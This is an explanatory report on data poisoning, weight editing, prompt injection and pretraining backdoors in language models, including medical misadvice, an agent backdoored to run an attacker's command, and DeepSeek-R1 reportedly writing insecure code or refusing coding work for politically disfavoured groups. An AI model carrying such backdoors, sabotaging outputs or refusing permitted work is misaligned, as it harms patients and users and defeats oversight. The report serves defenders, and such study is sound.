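| Llama 3.3 70B: recommends the vaccine | 99.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: dangerous drug combination | 3.0% | 86.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
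| Llama 3.3 70B: orders an MRI | 36.0% | 95.5% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

The two attacks had similar effects on most models, but PMC-Llama was the exception. The malicious prompt got it to recommend the dangerous combination for only 11% of patients, compared with 74% after poisoned fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues attribute the prompt's weaker effect to the model's generally poor understanding of instructions, so its resistance was not really a safety feature.

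Some of these results would be hard to interpret without the clean control. The original Llama 2 70B recommended the vaccine to 8% of patients, compared with 87% after clean fine-tuning and 2% after poisoned fine-tuning. A hospital that downloaded the poisoned version and saw so few recommendations could easily mistake it for an overcautious model, especially since its answers include plausible reasons, such as a patient's weak immune system.

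Yang and colleagues did find a trace of the poisoning in the weights. They had fine-tuned Llama 3.3 with LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product to W, giving W′ = W + BA. The largest values in A and B tended to be bigger when more of the training examples were poisoned. But this is visible only in comparison with a cleanly fine-tuned copy, which a buyer seldom has, and nobody knows what size would be suspicious on its own. Shrinking the weights cut the attack success rate for X-rays from 100% to 72% and had less effect on the tasks where the attack was strongest.

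Another check is to paraphrase the doctor's request and see whether the answer changes. Paraphrasing lowered the success rate of the fine-tuning attack by an average of about 43 percentage points for GPT-4o, but only 17 for Llama 3.3. When the attackers included paraphrased requests in their training data, the drop shrank to about 10 points for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama.

### False articles in the pretraining text

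An outsider can also plant false articles on the web for a developer to collect. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using The Pile, a popular public training dataset. Most of its medical content comes from PubMed, the US government's library of biomedical papers, but a significant part comes from crawled web pages that anyone could have written.

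Alber and colleagues used prompts that bypassed GPT-3.5-turbo's safeguards to generate 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens, for less than $100. The articles read like research papers and contradicted accepted practice, for example by playing down the risks of an operation. The team then trained models from scratch, replacing part of the training text with these articles. For models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 31 billion tokens, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text. For models with 4 billion weights, trained on 105 billion tokens, they went as low as 0.001%, which is about a million tokens, or 1,700 articles. At the study's prices, an attacker could generate that many for under $4.

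The team gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as a disease name followed by "treatment", let it continue, and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand for harm. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports that the reviewers were clinicians who did not know which model had written each passage. Even the model with 0.001% false text in its training data produced harmful passages significantly more often than the clean model.

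Alber and colleagues put the false articles directly into the training data, so they did not test how many would get past a real developer's filters. NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the team work, describes hiding the text in a web page's code, where human visitors can't see it, as one way to get it collected for training. The hospital's account also gives the impression that the team poisoned GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the poisoned models were small ones trained for the study.

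Three common remedies did not significantly reduce the harm: prompting the model to follow evidence-based medicine, giving it relevant PubMed abstracts before it answered, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The first two had little chance of working because these models had not been trained to follow instructions or use supplied text, so a current assistant might do better.

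### Editing single facts in the weights

A year before Yang and colleagues published, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, showed that an attacker with the weights doesn't need a poisoned dataset at all. Their method treats part of one layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers k (the key) represents a subject such as insulin, and a weight matrix W turns it into another list, v = Wk (the value), which steers the model towards "hyperglycaemia" as the condition that insulin treats. The attacker finds a value v′ that steers it towards "hypoglycaemia" instead, then changes W just enough to produce v′ from k. In the simplest version the change is

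W′ − W = (v′ − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

For any other key q, the output moves by (v′ − Wk)(kᵀq)/(kᵀk). If q has nothing in common with k, then kᵀq is zero and the output stays the same. A model can therefore be wrong about insulin and still answer correctly about asthma. (The published method also corrects for the usual overlap between keys.)

Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false facts on open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion weights by editing about 1% of the weights. The edits made the false completions much more likely, even when the team reworded the question. They were more effective than fine-tuning on the same statements and disturbed unrelated answers less.

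Han and colleagues recommend the hash check, which would reveal such an edit or any other change to a known model's file. It would not help against false articles in the pretraining text, because the developer's own file would already contain their effects. It also would not help against a malicious prompt, which does not change the file.

### Why exam scores miss these attacks

Hospitals often compare models by their scores on medical exams, and the attacks barely changed those scores. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, GPT-4o scored 80.2% after training on the poisoned drug data and 80.8% after training on the clean data. The model that Yang and colleagues trained to recommend needless tests did slightly better than the version trained on clean data. Alber and colleagues also found that their poisoned models matched the clean ones on standard benchmarks, but this is weaker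 evidence because models that small probably do little better than guessing on many exam questions.

Yang and colleagues say all their poisoned models performed at the same level as the clean ones, which is a slight overstatement. The anti-vaccine GPT-4o scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, while its clean counterpart scored 73.6%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But a buyer without the clean model for comparison would see only a respectable score.

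The main problem is that a benchmark can have too few questions on the poisoned subject to reveal the attack. MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions. If five of them touch that subject and the model gets all five wrong, its score falls by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 1.1 points at 80% accuracy. Exam results do change when the attacker corrupts the facts being tested. Han and colleagues injected 1,048 false statements tied to the questions of a US licensing exam, and Llama 3 8B changed 36% of its answers, but an attacker who wants to sell one drug has no reason to target exam questions this way.

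In 2026, Tian and Rizoiu ran a near-replication on a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. They further trained one copy on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body, and another on matching documents that correctly put it on the left. The first copy preferred the false location in all 12 targeted questions. On MMLU, a general benchmark of 14,042 questions, it scored 69.3% and the truthful copy 69.6%. Only six of those questions mention the spleen, and the poisoned copy correctly answered the two that ask where it is.

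A malicious prompt is even easier to miss because it sits in the application, and benchmark software usually sends its questions straight to the model. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an October 2026 review for health systems, calls models corrupted before deployment "indistinguishable" from clean ones under standard testing. That is roughly right for a buyer who looks only at scores. If a hospital ran 200 of its own notes through the complete application and counted how often the application recommended each drug and test, it would notice shifts as large as those in the table, provided it knew what to count and what rate to expect.

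### Checking the answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed a filter that checks each answer, whether or not the model has been compromised. GPT-4 breaks the answer into triplets of a concept, a relation and another concept, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". A small language model then looks for the closest match in a knowledge graph, a database of such triplets. The graph, BIOS, was compiled automatically from PubMed, and the version in the study held 416,302 triplets on 21,706 concepts. If the matched triplet is not in the graph, the filter flags the statement as potentially harmful. A separate rule reverses the verdict for negative statements, so that "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" passes.

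The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). It also flagged more than half of the harmless passages. Its precision was still high because precision depends on how common harmful passages are, and about 71% of the test passages were harmful. That share follows from the filter's published accuracy of 78.1%. If a share h of the passages was harmful, the filter missed 0.081h and wrongly flagged 0.919h × 0.197/0.803, or about 0.225h. Together these are the 21.9% of passages it got wrong, so h was about 0.71. The false alarms were therefore about 16% of all passages, and the harmless passages were about 29%.

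If a hospital's model gave 10,000 answers and 100 were harmful, the filter would, at the same error rates, raise about 92 correct alarms and 5,600 false ones, and staff would soon stop reading them. A better model might set off fewer false alarms, but the hospital would have to measure that on its own model's answers.

The filter is best suited to false statements that link two known concepts. One model that Han and colleagues edited described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. The graph should not contain this triplet, so the filter has a good chance of catching the statement, whichever attack produced it.

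Checking isolated triplets against the graph is poorly suited to catching much of what Yang and colleagues did. Recommending an MRI is wrong if the patient doesn't need one, and recommending ibuprofen is wrong if the patient already takes warfarin. The check misses these errors because it doesn't consider the patient, and it is true that an MRI can help diagnose many conditions and that ibuprofen treats pain. Advice against a vaccine can likewise rest on a real side effect. The graph's relations, such as "may treat" and "may cause", also offer no obvious way to represent a tenfold error in a dose. A sound new treatment will look false until someone adds it to the graph, and a fraudulent paper on PubMed could introduce a false triplet.

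The tested version sends every answer to GPT-4, an outside service, which defeats a main purpose of running the model locally. A local model could extract the triplets instead, but the published precision and recall would no longer apply.

### Newer and larger models

The prompt attack has transferred best to other models. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, inserted hidden instructions, some backed by invented research, into simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They got unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 conversations with the attack and 4 of 108 without it. They then tried to make the flagship models of October 2025 recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in all five attempts,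 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

The numbers are small, and all the models were closed. But the flagship attack altered messages in the user's browser before they reached the model, and hosting the model locally would not prevent that. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, an August 2026 paper on clinical oversight, describes instructions hidden in the material a tool reads as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data, for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. This seems right for a hospital that gets its weights from a reputable developer and checks the hash.

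Newer models don't seem to resist poisoned fine-tuning any better. Yang and colleagues found Llama 3.3 70B more susceptible than the Llama 2 models. In their attacks, the rates of needless CT scans and X-rays kept rising until about 75% of the examples were poisoned. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on 12 open-weight models, poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning data was enough to make 11 of the models give the attacker's output more than 70% of the time in their most susceptible setting. Standard benchmark scores fell by at most one point. The *PoisonForge* tasks were not medical, but the design of the poison mattered more than the size of the model, so a hospital can't expect a bigger model to protect it.

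The evidence on pretraining text is the hardest to extend. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be about 170,000 articles of the length that Alber and colleagues used. An attacker might need to poison a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents, and researchers have studied this question mainly with trigger-based backdoors. The more recent experiments on false facts used much higher doses. In the spleen experiment, 1,800 of the 3,000 training documents were about the spleen. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) reversed more than 55% of a model's answers on the targeted facts without lowering its overall performance, but with poisoning rates of 50% to 100%. These results show that a newer model can learn a false fact without its scores falling, but they don't confirm that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough to cause this.

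Asking a model directly about a suspect fact may also fail to show whether it will use that fact in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capital cities, then had them play a game in which a fixed rule turned each model's yes-or-no answers into a choice among eight cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time, but in the game they chose it only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than truthfully trained copies did. With less false training, the smallest model still gave the true capital for some countries when asked directly, but in some games about those countries its choice changed from the true city to the false one. By analogy, a medical model could state the correct use of a drug and still prescribe it wrongly.

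Repairing a poisoned model raises the same difficulty. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with corrected ones improved the model's answers to new medical questions, while deleting the same examples had little measurable effect. But when Tian and Rizoiu retrained poisoned models on the true capitals, the models preferred the right city in at least 96% of direct comparisons yet won only 10.8% of their games, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models given the same extra training won 88.4%. Poisoned models whose original training had included the true statements alongside the false ones won 82.7% after the correction. A hospital that has a model repaired should therefore test it again on whole cases, including the prescriptions and test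 orders it produces.

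## Backdoors planted in pretraining data

An outsider who wants to plant a backdoor in a large model has to get poisoned documents into its pretraining data, and the difficulty depends on how many documents the attack needs. Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 10 billion tokens, or about six million long documents, which few attackers could place. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of documents regardless of the dataset's size, one person might be able to write them all.

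### Gibberish from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested which assumption is right by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and each size was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using a fixed computing budget well. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of data. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they repeated each training run three times with different random seeds.

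Each poisoned document consisted of normal text, then a trigger, then randomly chosen tokens. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that researchers can measure this behaviour directly in a pretrained model, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a model useless on chosen web pages. In a hospital, the gibberish would be a nuisance, but staff would notice it.

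The measure of success was perplexity, which comes from the same penalty that drives training. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. If every token had a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30. Gibberish consists of improbable tokens, so its perplexity is much higher. The team let each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the two averages. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded.

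The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters and trained on 12 billion tokens under the standard rule of 20 tokens per parameter. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, it was 0.00016%. The attack worked equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest.

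The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in the runs with half and twice the data, which kept the model size fixed. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text, but that would not explain the result in these runs.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, from the halfway point with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The attack's success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Packing many of them into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the number of separate weight updates matters. The poisoning changed the model's scores on eight standard benchmarks by at most one percentage point.

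Fine-tuning gave similar results. In a test that fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples brought the attack's success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes therefore can't rely on the size of its dataset to dilute a few dozen poisoned notes.

### An agent that runs an attacker's command

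Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn and does limited harm. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more harmful behaviour in an agent that turns users' requests into computer commands. The agent would issue a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker, who could change the program at any time without touching the model again.

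The team pretrained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. All later training was clean. The team fine-tuned the models on example requests and answers, then trained them on preferences between safe and unsafe answers, and finally trained them with automatic rewards for correct commands.

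Researchers compared two kinds of backdoor trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker has to place in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was a company's name in a file path, which the victim's own request supplies. For a ministry, the equivalent would be its name in a file path on its own server, and the attacker would not have to do anything after the model's release.

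For each of about 1,000 test prompts, the team drew 32 responses from the agent. Pass@1 is the share of all responses that contain the attacker's command. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 responses contains it. Hu and colleagues emphasise Pass@32 because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for an agent that encounters the trigger once. The table gives averages over three runs, measured after all the clean training.

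| Model size | Company name, Pass@32 | Company name, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of about 92% thus corresponds to roughly one response in two. The gap is wider for the rare string, where 1.8% of responses contain the command but 10.5% of prompts produce it at least once in 32 attempts. If every response had the same 1.8% chance of containing the command, about 44% of prompts would produce it at least once (1 − 0.982³²). The successes must therefore be concentrated on certain prompts, so repeating a prompt that has failed many times will probably not help the attacker much.

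Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers. The prompts with the company name were requests to set up software, where downloading and running something is a natural step. The prompts with the rare string were unrelated tasks, such as checking logs, and the team had removed any that involved downloads or installation.

Without a trigger, the backdoor almost never appeared. On a standard set of 300 command-line requests, the poisoned models never issued the attacker's command after the clean training. On versions of the rare-string prompts without the string, they issued it in at most 0.06% of responses. Models trained without poison never issued it on any prompt. These tests show that the rare string was the trigger. They provide weaker evidence about the company name because they don't include software set-up requests that mention another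 company.

Capability scores could not be used to detect the backdoors either, because poisoned and clean models scored similarly. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks when poisoned and 58.3% when clean. After all training stages, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command in 67.2% of cases, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. They produced exact matches in 11.5% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

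Testing a model before fine-tuning can also give a misleading result. With the rare string, Pass@32 for the largest model rose from 0.4% straight after pretraining to 13.1% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning, probably because the pretrained model had not yet learned to act as an agent. A hospital that downloads a base model, tests it for backdoors and then trains it to use tools should repeat the tests afterwards.

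### A fixed number or a fixed share

The main experiments by Hu and colleagues can't settle this question, because every model size received the same amount of poison in the same amount of text. They also used far more poison than Souly and colleagues did. Poisoning 0.1% of the text took 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 gibberish documents in that study contained.

In another run, Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%. This is about 500,000 tokens, close to Souly's 420,000, but spread over 2,500 shorter documents. The 4-billion-weight agent then issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of the prompts containing the rare string (Pass@32). It did so in 0.07% of all responses (Pass@1), or about 22 out of 32,000. It never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. A tester who knew the trigger and tried 1,000 prompts once each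 would still have about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

With similar amounts of poison, Souly and colleagues got a reliable backdoor and Hu and colleagues got one that rarely worked. The two studies tested different behaviours and measured them differently, and Hu's models had also gone through three stages of clean training, while Souly's main models had gone through none. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five runs and never saw the command after the clean training, but their documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so this was an eighth of Souly's dose.

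The other low-dose runs fit neither a constant-number rule nor a constant-share rule. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, Pass@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. A constant-number rule predicts similar results for all three. Clean text increased with model size, so a constant-share rule predicts the highest success for the smallest model. However, each result comes from a single run, and chance had a large effect in these experiments. Even at the full dose, three runs of the largest model with the rare string gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%.

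Hu's main dose was about 500,000 documents. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would still need 500,000 if the number of documents matters, but 50 million if their share of the training data matters.

The question also matters for false claims, such as the medical misinformation in the previous section. Backdoors may be a special case because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger, whereas clean text also includes true claims that contradict false ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They pretrained small models on text that included praise for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. They then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to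 a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

In these experiments on small models, the number of poisoned tokens predicted the effect better than their share of the training data did. About 260,000 poisoned tokens, 0.01% of the data, moved a model with 65 million weights by 9.5 percentage points. About 284,000, only 0.001% of the data, moved a model with 709 million weights by 11.1 points. At a share of 0.001%, the smaller model moved by just 3.0 points. The poisoned text concerned whether Boeing is better than Airbus, which ordinary web text doesn't settle. A claim that contradicts thousands of medical articles may be harder to plant.

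*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a larger poisoned share of pretraining data does more general damage to a model, raising its perplexity on clean text. The paper did not measure backdoors.

### Models larger than these

The largest model in either study had 13 billion weights. Souly's results cover a roughly 22-fold range of model sizes and show no sign that larger models need more poisoned data. This is decent evidence that the same holds for somewhat larger models when the backdoor triggers the same simple behaviour. But many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, and the study tested no more than 40.

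Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because success rose with size in every configuration at the full dose. This is a long extrapolation from three sizes. For the company name, the lowest of the three runs at 4 billion weights (87.9%) was above the highest at 1.7 billion (83.5%), but for the rare string the ranges at neighbouring sizes overlapped. Large developers often add a stage focused on high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues do not know how this stage would affect a backdoor.

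The behaviour a backdoor triggers may matter as much as the size of the model. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that write insecure code or bypass safeguards than ones that produce gibberish. Fortune (2025) reported that Souly and colleagues consider the gibberish backdoor itself unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that Souly's result makes poisoning through the data supply more plausible, but does not accept that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

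Hu's agent does something more harmful, but its command is always the same string. Hu and colleagues did not test commands that adapt to the victim's system, or a coding agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program. A backdoor in a triage model could be simpler than any of these, since it only has to make the model output "routine" when the trigger appears. It might be as easy to plant as a backdoor that produces gibberish, and much harder for staff to notice, but neither study tested a classifier.

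### Getting the documents into the data

Both teams put the poison directly into the training data, whereas an outside attacker would first need the developer to collect it and fail to filter it out. Anthropic argues that this has always been the attacker's main difficulty, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poison by making the page longer.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted on other people's web pages. They did not post anything on live sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters behind Dolma 3, the dataset for Ai2's OLMo models. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters. The chance of success for a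 page chosen at random is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, or about 50 tokens, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the attacker needs as many tokens as 250 of Souly's documents contain, about 420,000, the number of pages rises to about 6.5 million. Hu's main dose of 500,000 documents would take nearly 400 million pages, even if each document fitted into a comment. Some sites also block automated posts in ways that the page's code doesn't reveal, which would lower the success rate, though an attacker could raise it by choosing pages well.

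These obstacles don't apply to an insider or a malicious developer, who can add documents after the filters have run. The experiments are therefore more realistic for a buyer worried about the developer than for one worried about outside attackers.

Filters can probably catch the crudest poison. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish of the kind Souly's team used, but about two-thirds of the false claims about companies survived. Hu and colleagues got their best results from documents that stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated an agent's conversations are easier to recognise, and they gave a Pass@32 of only 3.2% for the largest model with the company name.

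Hu and colleagues conclude that such prose gives filters few signals to detect. This may be too pessimistic for their own attack, because all the documents contained the same command and web address. A developer who searched the data for unfamiliar addresses that recur next to download commands would have a fair chance of finding the documents. A planted opinion or subtle bias would be harder to find because it has no fixed wording. Outsiders can run either search only if the developer publishes the data.

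### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor weakened slowly as Pythia continued training on clean text. They then fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, as few as 100 such examples reduced the success rate to below 30%. But these examples directly corrected the planted behaviour, and a hospital that doesn't know what a backdoor does cannot choose its training examples so precisely.

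In Hu's experiments, clean training had almost no effect on the stronger backdoor. For the largest model and the company name, Pass@32 was 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after training with rewards. The preference training covered harmful conversations and did not teach the agent to distrust downloads.

By contrast, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used clean preference training to remove the visible effects of a backdoor. They had planted it during fine-tuning in models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, to make the models answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time before the preference training and almost never afterwards, but they describe it as deactivated, not removed. It returned when they also poisoned the preference data, in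 one set-up with an amount of poisoned data that had little effect on a model without the earlier backdoor.

An attacker can also offer an already backdoored model for download. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether such backdoors survive further training, using coding agents that tried to send stored passwords to the attacker when a trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on clean, successful coding sessions cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Later training with rewards left the rates at 20% and 8%. They also showed that an attacker who prepares the model for such training can preserve much more of the backdoor.

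Planting the backdoor cut the 30-billion-weight model's success rate on a set of software problems from 33.7% to 6.7%. A buyer who compared the download's score with the original developer's would notice the drop. The same comparison would not reveal the changes in Hu's models, because they had carried the poison since pretraining.

The results may differ because later training works best when its examples conflict with the planted behaviour. Souly's corrections conflicted with it directly, as did Sanderson's preference training, which taught models to avoid harmful answers, but Hu's clean training did not. This explanation fits the results from Graf and colleagues less well. Their clean fine-tuning used general chat and safety examples, yet in the model with 1.3 billion weights it cut the shift towards the favoured company from 19.0 points to 2.6 at the highest dose. The smallest model kept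 about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%, whereas in Hu's experiments larger models kept more. Perhaps a backdoor survives because clean examples never contain its trigger, while any correction can affect a general preference. Nobody has tested both kinds of planted behaviour in the same models.

For a hospital or ministry, clean fine-tuning is therefore worth doing for its own sake, but it is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone. Methods for finding backdoors in finished weights may add some evidence (see the later section on audits). Hu and colleagues put more trust in controls on what the agent can do, because their backdoor must eventually issue a command, whatever triggers it. The operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only a short list of commands, and require a person to approve risky ones. Like the isolated network described earlier, these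 controls don't help when the harm is a misclassification, such as an urgent message marked as routine.

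## DeepSeek-R1 and the disputed finding on politically sensitive words

The researchers in the previous section knew which triggers to test because they had planted the backdoors themselves, but an auditor of someone else's model has to guess which words might change its behaviour. The auditor can test a guess by sending the same request many times and varying a single phrase. The American security company CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party.

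### One phrase, 30,250 requests

CrowdStrike ran the raw weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the answers. It wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. For each task, it varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction that an application sends to the model before each request. The prompt told the model that it was a coding assistant, and CrowdStrike added endings such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It sent each task five times with each of 121 prompt variants, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

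Without trigger words, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt ended "for an industrial control system based in Tibet", 27.2% contained severe vulnerabilities. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also says that mentioning Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China has banned) made the code significantly less secure, but it gives no other rates for these terms.

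In one example, R1 wrote sound code for handling PayPal payments. When the prompt also mentioned a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values into the code and did not produce valid PHP, the language requested. In a follow-up test with several triggers at once, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group and left the administrator's page open to anyone.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and CrowdStrike found that it often planned the code in detail and then replied with a one-line refusal. There was no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

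The refusals are much firmer evidence than the insecure code, because they are easy to count and the difference is several times larger. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) screened 46 models with 32 politically sensitive prompts and 32 matched ones, and also found that mainly models from China treated the sensitive prompts differently. However, a ministry would notice a refusal at once but might use a program with a weak login page for years without noticing the flaw.

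### How far to trust the judge

CrowdStrike used another language model as a judge to score every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, one person scored 85 randomly chosen answers with the same framework. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, which means about 77 right and 8 wrong, and its F1 score was 0.89. The usual formula is

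F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the vulnerable programs the judge caught, FP the secure ones it wrongly flagged, and FN the vulnerable ones it missed.

With eight errors, an F1 of 0.89 implies that the judge caught about 32 vulnerable programs. If the errors were split evenly between false positives and false negatives, the person rated about 36 of the 85 answers (42%) as vulnerable, more than double R1's baseline of 19%. The sample may have included answers from weaker models, or the check may have used a lower threshold than the published rates. CrowdStrike does not give the threshold, so it is hard to know how well the check applies to the main result.

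A judge that makes the same mistakes whatever the phrase will make a real difference look smaller. If it catches a share s of vulnerable programs and correctly passes a share c of secure ones, then

measured gap = (s + c − 1) × true gap.

If the errors are split evenly, s is 0.89 and c is 0.92, so a measured gap of 8.2 points would correspond to a true gap of about 10 points.

The error is more serious if it depends on the phrase. A program for a Tibetan customer may contain the word "Tibet" in a comment or a page title, and the judge may score such programs more harshly. Wrongly flagging one extra program in twelve would produce the whole gap. The human check can't rule this out because it covered only 85 answers, fewer than one per variant. An auditor can reduce the risk by removing names from the code before the judge sees it and having people score enough answers from both versions of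 the prompt.

### CrowdStrike's explanation

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply. Those steps could have taught the model negative associations with words such as "Falun Gong", which could then have made its work worse in general. This would be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones.

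The Washington Post had reported early results of the tests in September 2025. Its article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, offers three possible explanations: sabotage under government directives, lower-quality training code from regions such as Tibet, and the model itself inferring that a rebellious region should get flawed code.

Auditors with access to the training data could search it for flawed programs paired with particular names, or compare the quality of Tibetan and American projects. They could also repeat the later training without the political examples and see whether the gap disappeared. DeepSeek has not published the data, so CrowdStrike's explanation is plausible but untested.

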